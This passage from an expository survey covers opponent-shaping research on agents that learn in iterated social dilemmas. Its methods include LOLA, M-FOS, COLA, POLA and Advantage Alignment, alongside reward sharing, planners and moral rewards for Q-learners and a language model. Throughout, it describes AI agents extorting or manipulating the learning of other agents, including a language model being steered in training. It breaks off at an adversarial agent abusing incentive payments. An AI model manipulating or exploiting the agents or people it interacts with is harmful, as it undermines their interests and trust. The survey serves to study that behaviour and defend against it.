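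The victim's learning rule clearly worked badly, since defecting would have earned it a payoff of at least 1 per round. But the final payoffs come from games played after both models had stopped training, so they don't show how long a victim that kept learning would have stayed exploited. The researchers also adjusted the shaper's training settings for different victims, while a real victim might have settings that the adversary has not tuned for. The models also could not talk to each other. The experiment shows that this kind of manipulation can work on a language model's weights during training, but Gemma-2-2b-it is tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't show how well a larger model would resist.

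### One adversary among several learners

An adversary facing several learners can't always secure as much as it could against one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an adversary facing two no-regret learners earns less than its Stackelberg value. With several learners, this value is what the adversary would earn if they responded to its commitment with an equilibrium in which each chooses its moves independently. No-regret learners may instead settle into a correlated equilibrium, where their moves depend on each other as if they had all seen a shared signal. The adversary can guarantee only what it would earn by committing first and then facing a correlated equilibrium.

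Arslantas and colleagues simulated a three-player game in which one strategic player faced two Q-learners with interests opposed to its own. The strategic player lost 0.147 on average when it also used Q-learning. Planning cut this loss to 0.081 and reduced each learner's average gain from 0.147 to 0.081. The strategic player still lost overall, so knowing the others' learning rule did not make up for a game that favoured them.

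Another simulation had two players with opposite interests and a third player with rewards of its own. All three began as Q-learners. When one of the opposed players switched to planning, its average reward rose from 0.364 to 0.500, and the third player's rose from 0.428 to 0.488. The other opposed player then started planning too and did slightly worse than before. This small loss probably comes from the approximations in the method, because an exact planner could always do at least as well by imitating a Q-learner. The third player remained a Q-learner throughout and still earned more than when nobody planned. Whether manipulation harms a third player depends on how that player's rewards relate to the manipulator's.

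These games were not prisoner's dilemmas, and the groups had only three members, so the games offer little evidence about one adversary in a large population playing the prisoner's dilemma.

### Defences and what they cost

Keeping the learning rule secret seems to give little protection against an adversary that has practised on similar learners. DUOS is not given its opponent's rule, yet it exploited a naive learner whose steps were at least two and a half times as large as those of any learner it had trained against. Secrecy would stop an exact planner like Arslantas and colleagues', which needs to know the rule.

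An agent can also prevent this kind of steering if it stops learning, but then it can no longer adapt, and an adversary can look for the best reply to its fixed strategy. No-regret learning over single moves also prevents the steering, but it leads to mutual defection.

Lee and colleagues tried training DUOS against its own exploiters. In each of six stages, they trained a new adversary that could see DUOS's current strategy, added it to the training opponents, and trained DUOS further. In matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, this reduced the advantage that a newly trained exploiter could gain over DUOS from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS's tournament score hardly changed, at 2.18 with the extra training and 2.16 without it. The defence increased DUOS's training from 800 steps to 2,000, and each exploiter needed its own training.

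The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* suggests that agents could detect extortion and then punish it, report it to a trusted authority, or refuse to deal with the extortioner. Punishing hurts both sides, at least at first, and none of the artificial agents that played against M-FOS learned to punish, except possibly M-FOS itself. Refusing to deal works only where other partners are available. The article also warns that if agents defend themselves with more and more sophisticated learning, those who can afford the most computing will be the safest.

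It also suggests that more people use M-FOS, because two M-FOS agents cooperate. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, however, M-FOS agents that had trained only against naive learners had the second-lowest score of nine methods when they played copies of themselves. Against Shaper, M-FOS scored 1.42 a round and Shaper scored 1.35, not much better than mutual defection. Skill at exploiting naive learners doesn't help two manipulators cooperate, so wider use of M-FOS would help only if the agents had also trained with others like themselves.

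### When manipulation helps everyone

Changing the manipulator's reward can make the same methods produce cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that when M-FOS was rewarded for the average payoff of both players, it led every opponent tested to full mutual cooperation. Similarly, when two copies of DUOS met in training, each received the average of their payoffs, and the finished agents cooperated with copies of themselves in 99.8% of the final rounds. They still exploited naive learners, because DUOS had trained on its own payoff alone in those games.

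Garcia Segura and colleagues gave their language-model shaper 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3 and left the victim's rewards unchanged. The two models then learned to cooperate, and the victim earned 2.86 a round instead of 1. They also tested a stag hunt, in which two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who hunts it alone earns nothing. Two naive learners usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30 each. When a shaper that pursued only its own reward replaced one of them, both players averaged 3.96. In Arslantas and colleagues' three-player game, a strategic player who shared the Q-learners' interests raised everyone's average from 0.159 to 0.240.

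A manipulator with purely selfish goals can also help its partner in a game where their interests partly conflict. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such manipulator, Shaper, and tested it in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players move around a grid and have to work toward cooperation or defection over many steps. Two naive learners playing each other earned 5.56 each per episode. When Shaper replaced one of them, it earned 22.4 and the remaining learner earned 21.5. One version of M-FOS earned 15.5 in this game, while the learner it was shaping earned 23.9.

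Khan and colleagues also tested Shaper in a version of the coin-collecting game, where it scored 4.63 per episode and the learner scored −3.35.

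## How agents that anticipate each other's learning come to cooperate

Most of the manipulators in the previous section faced opponents that did not try to steer them in return. When both players account for how their own play changes what the other learns, they can learn to cooperate, even though each still pursues only its own reward. LOLA was the first learning algorithm built on this idea, and researchers took several years to explain why it worked.

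### The extra term in LOLA

LOLA adds one term to the naive learner's update. Let p be the player's list of cooperation probabilities, q the opponent's list, and U the player's payoff. The naive update is

p ← p + α ∂U/∂p,

where α is the learning rate and ∂U/∂p is the list of slopes.

Foerster and colleagues had the player consider the strategy its opponent will have after the opponent's own next update. If the opponent is a naive learner with payoff W, it will change its strategy by

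Δq = η ∂W/∂q.

Here η, the look-ahead rate, is the learning rate that the player expects the opponent to use. The player now tries to raise U(p, q + Δq), its payoff after the opponent has learned. For a small Δq, this is roughly

U(p, q) + Δq · ∂U/∂q.

The opponent's slopes depend on whom it is playing, so Δq depends on p, and the player can influence it. Allowing for this gives LOLA's update:

p ← p + α [∂U/∂p + η (∂U/∂q) · (∂²W/∂p∂q)].

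The first term in the brackets is the naive slope. In the extra term, ∂²W/∂p∂q is how much a change in the player's strategy alters the opponent's slopes, and ∂U/∂q is the player's gain from a change in the opponent's strategy. Their product is the player's gain from redirecting the opponent's next step.

The donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 has the same payoff differences as LOLA's reward table. Suppose both players are reactive and cooperate half the time, whatever the other did on the previous move. The next table gives the two terms, calculated from long-run average payoffs, for p(C), the player's chance of cooperating after the opponent cooperated, and p(D), its chance of cooperating after the opponent defected.

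| | Naive slope | Extra term | Total if η = 0.1 | Total if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(C) | −0.5 | +2η | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| p(D) | −0.5 | −2η | −0.7 | −2.5 |

The naive slope lowers both probabilities. The extra term raises p(C) and lowers p(D), because both changes make the player more reciprocal and so give a naive opponent more reason to cooperate. If η is above 1/4, p(C) rises while p(D) falls, and the strategy moves toward tit-for-tat. Once each player's reciprocity exceeds 1/2, the naive slope favours cooperation too. With a smaller η, both probabilities fall at first, as they do for naive learners.

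### What LOLA achieved

Over 50 runs, pairs of memory-one LOLA agents with exact slopes earned an average of −1.06 a round, close to the −1 from steady cooperation and well above the naive pairs' −1.98. By Foerster and colleagues' measure, agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0% under LOLA and 20.8% under naive learning. The 20.8% can't be the share of naive pairs that cooperated, because the naive average would then have been about −1.79. When LOLA agents estimated their slopes from sampled games, their average fell to −1.17.

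Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learner, including a second-order version of LOLA that expects its opponent to use LOLA.

| Players | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA and naive | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Second-order LOLA and LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

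A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA whether its opponent is naive or already uses LOLA, and the switch also helps the opponent. Second-order LOLA brought no further gain. Foerster and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that LOLA would not start an arms race, but they warned that an adversary using a broader search might still exploit it. One of the two versions of M-FOS later did.

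LOLA also played in a tournament against four older learning algorithms, including two kinds of Q-learner, with 1,000 games of 200 rounds for each pair. It had the highest average payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. The opponents came from a 2002 paper, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### LOLA's false assumption about its opponent

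When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. A second-order agent assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, so it is wrong about another second-order agent, and each higher order has the same problem. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) proved that if the sequence of orders converges, then under some technical conditions the agents at its limit predict each other correctly. But the sequence doesn't always converge. In one simple game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the predicted step roughly doubles with each order. The COLA method avoids the sequence by training two neural networks, one for each player, to output updates that are the right responses to each other.

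A LOLA agent acts as if its opponent will adapt to it and it need not adapt in return, so two LOLA agents can abandon a stable outcome for one that is worse for both. Earlier researchers called this arrogance and had hoped that correct predictions would prevent it. Willi and colleagues proved that agents with correct predictions can also abandon stable outcomes in this way. COLA's main advantage was that its updates converged over a wider range of look-ahead rates.

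In the repeated dilemma, every method tested in the COLA paper defected at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, COLA came close to the best total payoff, while higher-order LOLA diverged. It is unclear how similar COLA's strategy was to tit-for-tat, because the paper's introduction states that COLA does not find tit-for-tat, but its results section describes the strategy as a noisy version of tit-for-tat.

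The comparison also included competitive gradient descent, which other researchers had considered related to LOLA. Willi and colleagues proved that its simplified form is the same as an older method that predicts the opponent's next step but treats that step as given. Competitive gradient descent ended in mutual defection even at the high look-ahead rate. To reach cooperation here, an agent therefore has to predict what its opponent will learn and also account for its own influence on that learning.

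### How extortion turns into cooperation

Correct predictions seem to do little to explain why LOLA agents cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues traced the cooperation to extortion. They studied a learning-aware agent that chooses a memory-one strategy to maximise its total payoff while a naive opponent takes a series of learning steps.

When trained only against naive learners, these agents learned to extort them, using strategies that closely resembled Press and Dyson's extortionate ones. Agents that began by always defecting also learned extortion, although they had only one profitable first step. This was to cooperate occasionally after DC, when they had just exploited the opponent, because it rewarded the opponent for having cooperated.

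Two extortioners initially hold each other to the payoff for mutual defection, but each also faces an opponent that rewards cooperation. An extortioner divides whatever the pair earns above mutual defection in a fixed proportion, and with the usual rewards every other outcome earns the pair more in total. A player that sometimes cooperates after mutual defection therefore raises both its own payoff and the extortioner's, so each player can move toward cooperation by following the ordinary gradient of its own payoff. When Meulemans and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other, they did learn to cooperate. The same process also explains why M-FOS's training schedule, which began with naive learners, succeeded.

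In a mixed population, games against naive learners pull an agent away from defection and toward extortion, while games against other learning-aware agents push it from extortion toward cooperation. In 32 runs, learning-aware agents in mixed populations came to cooperate, but those that met only each other stayed in mutual defection. When two learning-aware agents play, neither sees the other learn during the game, so each can follow only the ordinary payoff gradient, as in a naive pair.

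Always defecting is no longer an equilibrium in the mixed population, because an agent gains by teaching the naive learners to cooperate. Strict tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either, because a slightly different strategy teaches the naive learners faster. However, the strategies that replace tit-for-tat still cooperate fully with each other.

LOLA combines the same pressures in a different way. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts with the real opponent's strategy. If the imagined learner takes only a few steps, it stays close to that strategy, so the LOLA agent is still partly responding to the real opponent. If it takes many steps, it moves away from that strategy, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues tested between one and 20 imagined steps and found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when the number was small and earned little when it was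 large. A new naive learner trained against a fixed strategy from the 20-step runs gave in to unfair cooperation, so the low payoffs had come from mutual extortion rather than unconditional defection. Adding the ordinary payoff slope to LOLA's update raised these payoffs. LOLA's false assumption that its opponent is a naive learner therefore seems useful, because the imagined learner has the same effect as real naive learners in a mixed population.

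All these tests used exact gradients. Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG, a method that learns from play without access to the opponent's strategy or learning rule. A naive learner typically updates after a batch of parallel games, so a single move has little effect on the update, but that effect carries over to every game in the next batch. COALA-PG credits the move with its effect on all those games. In a repeated dilemma where three-quarters of opponents were naive, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. Agents with the same neural network ended up defecting when they used M-FOS's rule, which gives too much weight to the current game.

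### Adapting within a single game

Earlier methods need either two kinds of learner or an imagined learner. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents can learn to cooperate without either. They used sequence models, which are neural networks that use the whole history of the game to choose each move. Such a network can adapt its play during a game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning.

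Each game lasted 100 rounds, with rewards of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy, with all five probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard form of reinforcement learning that treats other agents as part of the environment. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which they introduced, trains a network to predict moves and rewards. It uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then shifts the agent's play toward moves with better simulated results. PPI agents first trained on 200,000 games between random memory-one players. They then went through 30 phases of play and retraining, with 20,000 new games in each.

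Across 10 runs with different random seeds, both methods led to cooperation between the learning agents. Weis and colleagues then changed the setup in two ways:

- They removed the memory-one players, so that agents trained only against another learner.
- They kept the mixed pool but identified the opponent at the start of each game, by giving the agent a memory-one player's exact probabilities or a marker for another learner.

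Both changes led to mutual defection. The second result is stronger evidence because those agents faced the same kinds of opponents and had more information about them. For PPI, the first change also replaced the initial training games with random moves, so that test doesn't isolate the effect of the mixed pool.

An agent that has to work out its opponent's strategy during a game is open to extortion. If the opponent usually cooperates after the agent does, the agent should cooperate more, because that is the best reply to a memory-one player that behaves this way. A learning opponent can exploit this by deliberately cooperating just enough to keep the agent cooperating while taking the larger share of the payoff. The agent's adaptation over 100 rounds therefore works like a naive learner's updates over many games. The agent's weights also change between games, and this slower learning can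 discover how to exploit the adaptation of others. Every agent is therefore both a naive learner and a learning-aware one. If an agent knows its opponent's identity from the start, it can learn a fixed response to other learners, which gives them nothing to influence during the game.

Weis and colleagues tested each step of this explanation separately with PPI agents. They first trained an agent only against memory-one players, and it learned to identify its opponent's strategy and switch to the best reply during the game. They then held that agent's weights fixed and trained a new agent against it, which learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two such extortioners against each other. Each drew the other toward cooperation within a game, and the weight updates strengthened this over many games.

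The evidence for A2C is less clear. The A2C agent earned about 1.25 a round from its fixed victim, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI agent, but its play was irregular and may have relied on peculiarities of the victim's network. When pairs of A2C extortioners trained against each other, they first moved toward cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection.

Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in a similar way, since they already learn in context and train on diverse data. The experiments do not test this, because they used only small recurrent networks and the two-move dilemma. Uniformly random memory-one players are also a convenient source of variety, and the opponents a deployed agent meets may give it much less reason to adapt. Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI training has at least one resting point under certain assumptions,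 but not that the agents cooperate there.

### The same strategy stored in different ways

Another problem with LOLA appeared when researchers replaced its five probabilities with a neural network. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that the outcome depends on how an agent stores its strategy. For example, many programs store a probability p as its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and use the slopes to update that number. The same payoff slope then changes a probability of 0.99 about 640 times less than a probability of 0.5, whereas both would change equally if the agent stored the probabilities themselves.

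Zhao and colleagues changed how memory-one strategies were stored. Every strategy was still available, but one of each player's five stored numbers now affected all five probabilities, and LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. With neural networks, LOLA often ended in unconditional defection in the same game. They also gave two networks different weights that produced identical behaviour, and after a single LOLA update the strategies were very different. This is a serious problem when an agent must infer its opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves, because it cannot tell from them how the opponent stores that strategy.

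Zhao and colleagues' alternative, POLA, limits how much an update changes an agent's behaviour instead of how much it changes its parameters, and assumes that the opponent updates in the same way. They proved that identical strategies then remain identical after an update, provided the best update is unique. The exact calculation is usually too difficult, so POLA approximates it with repeated gradient steps. It reached reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA in several games, including when agents had to estimate their opponents' strategies. But each update takes more computation because of the repeated steps.

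### From the reward table to the Coin Game

The Coin Game has the same rewards as the coin-collecting game in which McAvoy and colleagues tested their enforcer. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its colour. In the Coin Game, though, players have to move around a small grid to reach the coins, so cooperating takes a sequence of moves. Each player uses a neural network.

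Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately. Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could see each other's network parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them. A coin adds 1 point to the players' combined score if the player of that colour takes it and subtracts 1 if the other player does, so naive learners gained nothing on average. LOLA agents therefore achieved about 60% of the possible gain from cooperation when they could see each other's parameters and about 20% when they had to estimate them.

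| Setting | LOLA's result | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dilemma, exact slopes | −1.06 a round | 94% |
| Repeated dilemma, estimated slopes | −1.17 a round | 83% |
| Coin Game, parameters visible | about 80% own colour | about 60% |
| Coin Game, parameters estimated | about 60% own colour | about 20% |

LOLA's success carried over only partly. Its performance fell most when the agents could no longer see each other's parameters, and real agents would rarely have that access.

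LOLA's extra term is also expensive to estimate for large networks, because it requires second derivatives. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced it with a simpler calculation. The advantage of a move is how much better its result is than the player's average expectation in that situation. If A is the player's advantage from the current move and B is the opponent's, the algorithm replaces A in an ordinary learning update with

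A + βδ × (discounted sum of the player's past advantages) × B,

where β sets the strength of the extra term. If the game has gone well for the player so far, it becomes more likely to choose moves that benefit the opponent. If the game has gone badly, it becomes more likely to choose moves that hurt the opponent. This is reciprocity much like tit-for-tat's. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain assumptions, so the simpler method keeps the main part of LOLA's mechanism.

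They also proved that the extra term disappears when the agents are already in an equilibrium. Advantage Alignment therefore can't push agents out of an equilibrium they are already exactly in, whether it is a good one or mutual defection. It needs information about the opponent's payoffs, as McAvoy and colleagues' enforcer does.

Duque and colleagues' agents learned strategies close to tit-for-tat in a 16-round iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the researchers' version of the Coin Game, which had a penalty of 3 instead of 2, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors could not exploit them.

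A negotiation game gave similar results. Two agents claim shares of items that one of them values at 5 and the other at 1. If both claim as much as they can of every item, each averages 1.5 per item. If each claims 5 units of the items it values at 5 and 1 unit of the others, each averages 2.17. Ordinary learners made the largest claims they could on every item. Learners trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by unconditional defectors.

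### Results in Melting Pot

Meulemans and colleagues tested COALA-PG on a simplified two-player version of CleanUp, a game from Melting Pot, which is a collection of games for testing groups of learning agents. Players earn points by picking apples, but apples stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Each player would rather pick apples while the other cleans. Either player can also freeze the other for five steps.

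Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents did less of the cleaning and earned more than agents trained with earlier methods. The naive learners also earned more than against those other agents, because the river was cleaner and the players froze each other less often. When COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed population, they shared the cleaning more equally with each other. The mechanism therefore worked in a game where cooperation takes many moves, although Meulemans and colleagues started the naive learners as copies of the learning-aware agents because they would have taken too long to learn the mixed-population game from scratch.

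Duque and colleagues used a larger Melting Pot game, Commons Harvest, in which seven players share six apple bushes. Eaten apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so players who harvest too quickly can destroy the supply. Each player sees only the area around it. In the tests, five copies of the trained agent played alongside two agents that overharvested.

Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a reference agent trained for a billion steps scores 1. The best competing method scored 0.94. In the games that Duque and colleagues examined, their agents kept more bushes alive for longer than ordinary learners or learners trained on combined rewards. But the scores come from the best of 10 trained agents, chosen under the rules of a Melting Pot contest, so they don't show how often training succeeds. They also measure how many apples the five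 copies ate, so agents could score well by harvesting carefully without reciprocating.

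## What happens when someone changes the rewards

Most of the agents described so far had to learn to cooperate under a fixed reward table. But a developer chooses which rewards its agent learns from, players can agree to pay each other, and an outsider can add bonuses and fines. A large enough change makes cooperation the better move in every round, so even a naive learner without memory will learn to cooperate. Someone who wants to prevent cooperation can use the same methods.

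### Sharing rewards

Suppose each player passes a share s of its reward to the other. With rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, sharing changes nothing after CC or DD, because the players pass each other equal amounts. If only one player defects, it passes on 5 × s and gets nothing back, because the other player earned 0. The table gives the player's reward after sharing.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
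|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 5s |
| **Player defects** | 5 − 5s | 1 |

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting in a single round if two conditions hold:

- Against a cooperator, 3 ≥ 5 − 5s, so s ≥ 0.4.
- Against a defector, 5s ≥ 1, so s ≥ 0.2.

When s is between 0.2 and 0.4, each player does best by doing the opposite of what its opponent does. Once s reaches 0.4, cooperating is the best move whatever the opponent does, although at exactly 0.4 defecting against a cooperator does equally well.

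Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, measure a game by the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while cooperation remains the best move. When T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 1 and 0, each player can keep three quarters and must give the other player a quarter. In any prisoner's dilemma, the share given away, s, must be at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − S) and (P − S)/(T − S). This minimum is one third for the reward table common in machine learning papers.

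The same share is needed in a repeated game with a known last round, because the players reason backward from the end. If they don't know when the game will end, a smaller share can help. If each player passes 10% of its reward to the other, the rewards of 5 and 0 become 4.5 and 0.5, which lowers the discount threshold for win-stay, lose-shift from 1 to 0.75.

Players in larger groups may have to share much more of their rewards. In one of Willis and colleagues' games, a defector gains 1 point and a cooperator gives 3 points, split equally among the others. Each player can keep three quarters of its reward in a group of two, but only a quarter in a group of ten. If each cooperator instead gives all 3 points to one particular neighbour, players can keep three quarters in a group of any size, as long as each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it.

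The agreement has to bind both sides. Suppose s is 0.4 and one player stops sharing its reward while the other continues. The player that still shares receives nothing from the other, so its best move is to defect. The player that stopped sharing still receives 40% of the other's reward, so against a defector it earns 2 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting. Once both have adjusted, the player that broke the agreement earns 2 and the other earns 3. Breaking the agreement therefore benefits a player only until its partner adapts, but that may be long enough to tempt it. Willis and colleagues suggest enforcing agreements through legal contracts, self-executing code, or programs that inspect each other before playing.

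Sharing can also seem unfair when one player stands to earn more than the other. Willis and colleagues consider a game in which one player's rewards are about three times the other's, so that mutual cooperation earns them 9 and 3. The agreement that secures cooperation leaves each with 6. The richer player still gets more than the 3 it would earn from mutual defection, but it could reasonably ask for a larger share.

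*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games that unfold over many steps. In one example, players choose how much to contribute to the group, and sharing a moderate amount of their rewards leads them to contribute only part of what they could.

### An outside planner

Players who can't reach an agreement may still cooperate if a third party changes their incentives. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) introduced a planning agent that sees both players' moves and then raises or lowers each player's reward by up to 3 points. The planner tries to maximise the players' total original reward, minus a small penalty for the changes it makes.

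The planner's payments don't change this total directly. They matter only because they change what the players learn, so the planner has to look ahead to the players' next update, as a LOLA agent does. Leaving out the cost term, its rule is

w ← w + ρ × sum over players of [η (∂²E/∂w∂θ) (∂V/∂θ)].

w is the settings of the planner's neural network, and ρ is its learning rate. For each player, θ determines the probability of cooperating, η is the learning rate and E is the expected extra reward. V is the total of the original rewards. The first bracket is how much a change in the planner's payments would alter the player's slope, and the second is how much V would rise if that player cooperated more.

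The players were naive learners without memory, and each began with a 25% chance of cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 point and raises the total by 2. The planner therefore needs to raise the reward for cooperating, relative to defecting, by just over 1 point.

Baumann and colleagues also tested two related games with R = 3 and P = 1. In Chicken (T = 3.5, S = 2), a player does better by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. In the stag hunt (T = 2, S = 0), each player does best by matching the other's move. The table shows how often both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs, after 4,000 rounds of learning and after another 4,000 without the planner.

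| | Never a planner | With the planner | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation continued in the stag hunt because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there, so the planner only had to get the players to it. In the other two games, a memoryless player whose opponent cooperates gains by defecting, so at least one player returned to defection. The figure for Chicken varied widely between runs and would probably have fallen further with more time. The players' total reward in Chicken dropped only from 5.995 to 5.728, because they still receive a combined 5.5 when one defects and the other cooperates.

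In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner had to stay in place, but its payments fell toward zero. It rewarded cooperation at first, then switched to fining defections once the players mostly cooperated, because fining the few remaining defections cost less than rewarding every act of cooperation.

Players with memory might keep cooperating after the planner leaves, but only if they have already learned to reciprocate. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin found that unconditional cooperators in fixed pairs drifted back to defection. A planner that rewards every act of cooperation gives players no reason to learn reciprocity.

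Baumann and colleagues also limited the planner to moving rewards from one player to the other. Mutual cooperation fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in the stag hunt, but hardly changed in Chicken. Redistribution can't make mutual cooperation more attractive to both players or mutual defection less attractive to both, which is what the stag hunt requires.

A more serious limitation is that the planner in these tests calculated its effects exactly. When it had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. The exact version also worked in a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

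### Payments that agents learn to make

Agents can also learn to offer incentives themselves, which removes the need for a separate planner. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduced a method called LIO, in which each agent learns both how to play and how much to reward other agents for their moves. An agent first predicts how its rewards will change the recipients' next update. It then simulates play after that update and adjusts the rewards to raise its own payoff from the game, minus a penalty for giving rewards.

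The source of the payments matters. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) points out that LIO's incentives aren't deducted from the giver's own reward, so agents can create rewards that the game never supplied. Other methods are closer to payments between real businesses. Some require agents to split what they have earned, and others use contracts under which agents receive gifts only if they behave in an agreed way.

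Even voluntary gifts can help players who need to trust each other. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let selfish agents give away some of their reward in coordination games where the best joint outcome is risky. With gifting, agents reached that outcome from more starting points. As in Baumann and colleagues' stag hunt, though, that outcome was already an equilibrium without gifts.

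### Moral rewards for Q-learners

A developer who can't change what other agents earn can still change the rewards their own agent learns from. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) trained Q-learners on rewards based on moral theories. The agents saw both players' last moves and played a game with rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which are spaced the same as those in LOLA's table. The next table shows the rewards that four kinds of agent received in training.

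| Agent | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: its own game reward | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian: the sum of both rewards | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality: 1 − (difference ÷ sum) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness: 5 for cooperating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A fifth agent, called deontological after the branch of ethics concerned with duties, lost 5 points whenever it defected against an opponent that had cooperated in the previous round, and received 0 otherwise. A sixth was rewarded half for equality and half for kindness.

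Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times. By the end, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated with each other. Selfish agents always defected and exploited all four of these types in every run.

The utilitarian reward is equivalent to passing half of one's reward to the other player, well above the share needed for cooperation in this game. But a moral reward, unlike a sharing agreement, changes only one player's incentives. The selfish opponent still earns 4 by defecting against a cooperator, so it has no reason to stop.

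The deontological agent's steady cooperation with selfish opponents is harder to interpret. Its reward penalises defection only after the opponent cooperates, so after the opponent defects, both moves earn 0. The agent presumably cooperates then because of how the program breaks ties. A different tie-breaking rule might have produced something like tit-for-tat, which would have resisted exploitation.

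The equality agent defended itself against selfish opponents, but the result was mutual defection. Two equality agents also ended in mutual defection half the time, since they have no reason to prefer CC to DD when both outcomes give the two players equal payoffs. Equality agents also exploited the more cooperative types in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to unfinished learning, because longer training slowly led to cooperation. Adding kindness at equal weight removed the defensive behaviour.

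The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents also always cooperated with each other in the stag hunt, but two equality agents ended in mutual defection in 48% of runs. Even selfish agents reached mutual cooperation with the four cooperative types in over 55% of stag hunt runs and over 40% of Chicken runs. A moral reward therefore puts an agent at most risk in the prisoner's dilemma, where its opponent gains by defecting whatever the agent does.

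### Moral rewards for a language model

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that language models often fail to act morally when doing so lowers their payoff, even in games with an explicit moral context. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested whether training on moral rewards could change this. The study used gemma-2-2b-it, the small Google model that Garcia Segura and colleagues later used for their shaping experiment.

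The model received the reward table (4, 3, 1 and 0), the last round's moves and the resulting points. The prompt called the moves action1 and action2 instead of "cooperate" and "defect", so that the model could not simply repeat text about the prisoner's dilemma from its training data. After each answer, a standard reinforcement learning method adjusted the model's weights, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The opponent was either tit-for-tat or another language model that was also learning.

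The researchers compared the game's own reward with two moral rewards. As before, the utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points, and the deontological reward penalised defection against an opponent that had just cooperated. Every version also penalised answers other than the two permitted moves.

The model learned to follow the moral rewards even though it was prompted to get the highest possible score for itself. Moral training could also reverse a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier from the game's own reward. This may be useful to developers, who usually have to correct an existing model rather than start again.

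Tennant and colleagues then tried the trained models on four other two-player games, and some of the moral strategies carried over. But the transfer failed when they swapped the action labels, which suggests that the models had partly learned to prefer a particular label instead of working out what each move did to the players. *MoralReason* (2025) also argues that the test games were too similar to the training game to establish general moral learning. It adds that the training rewarded only the final choice, so we can't tell what reasoning produced it.

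Developers can also train a model without rewards, using examples of the desired choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) did this with GPT-4o in a version of the dilemma where one player moves first. The researchers calculated the best choices for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one, then used each set as training answers. This avoids the uncertainty of trial and error, but the designer has to know the right choice in advance.

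### When one agent abuses the incentives

Payments between agents give an adversary another way to influence them, besides its moves in the game. Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PIMbot*, studied this with simulated robots that used LIO. One robot became the adversary and could manipulate either the payments or its own play:

- It could ignore the payments it received while still paying others to do what it wanted.
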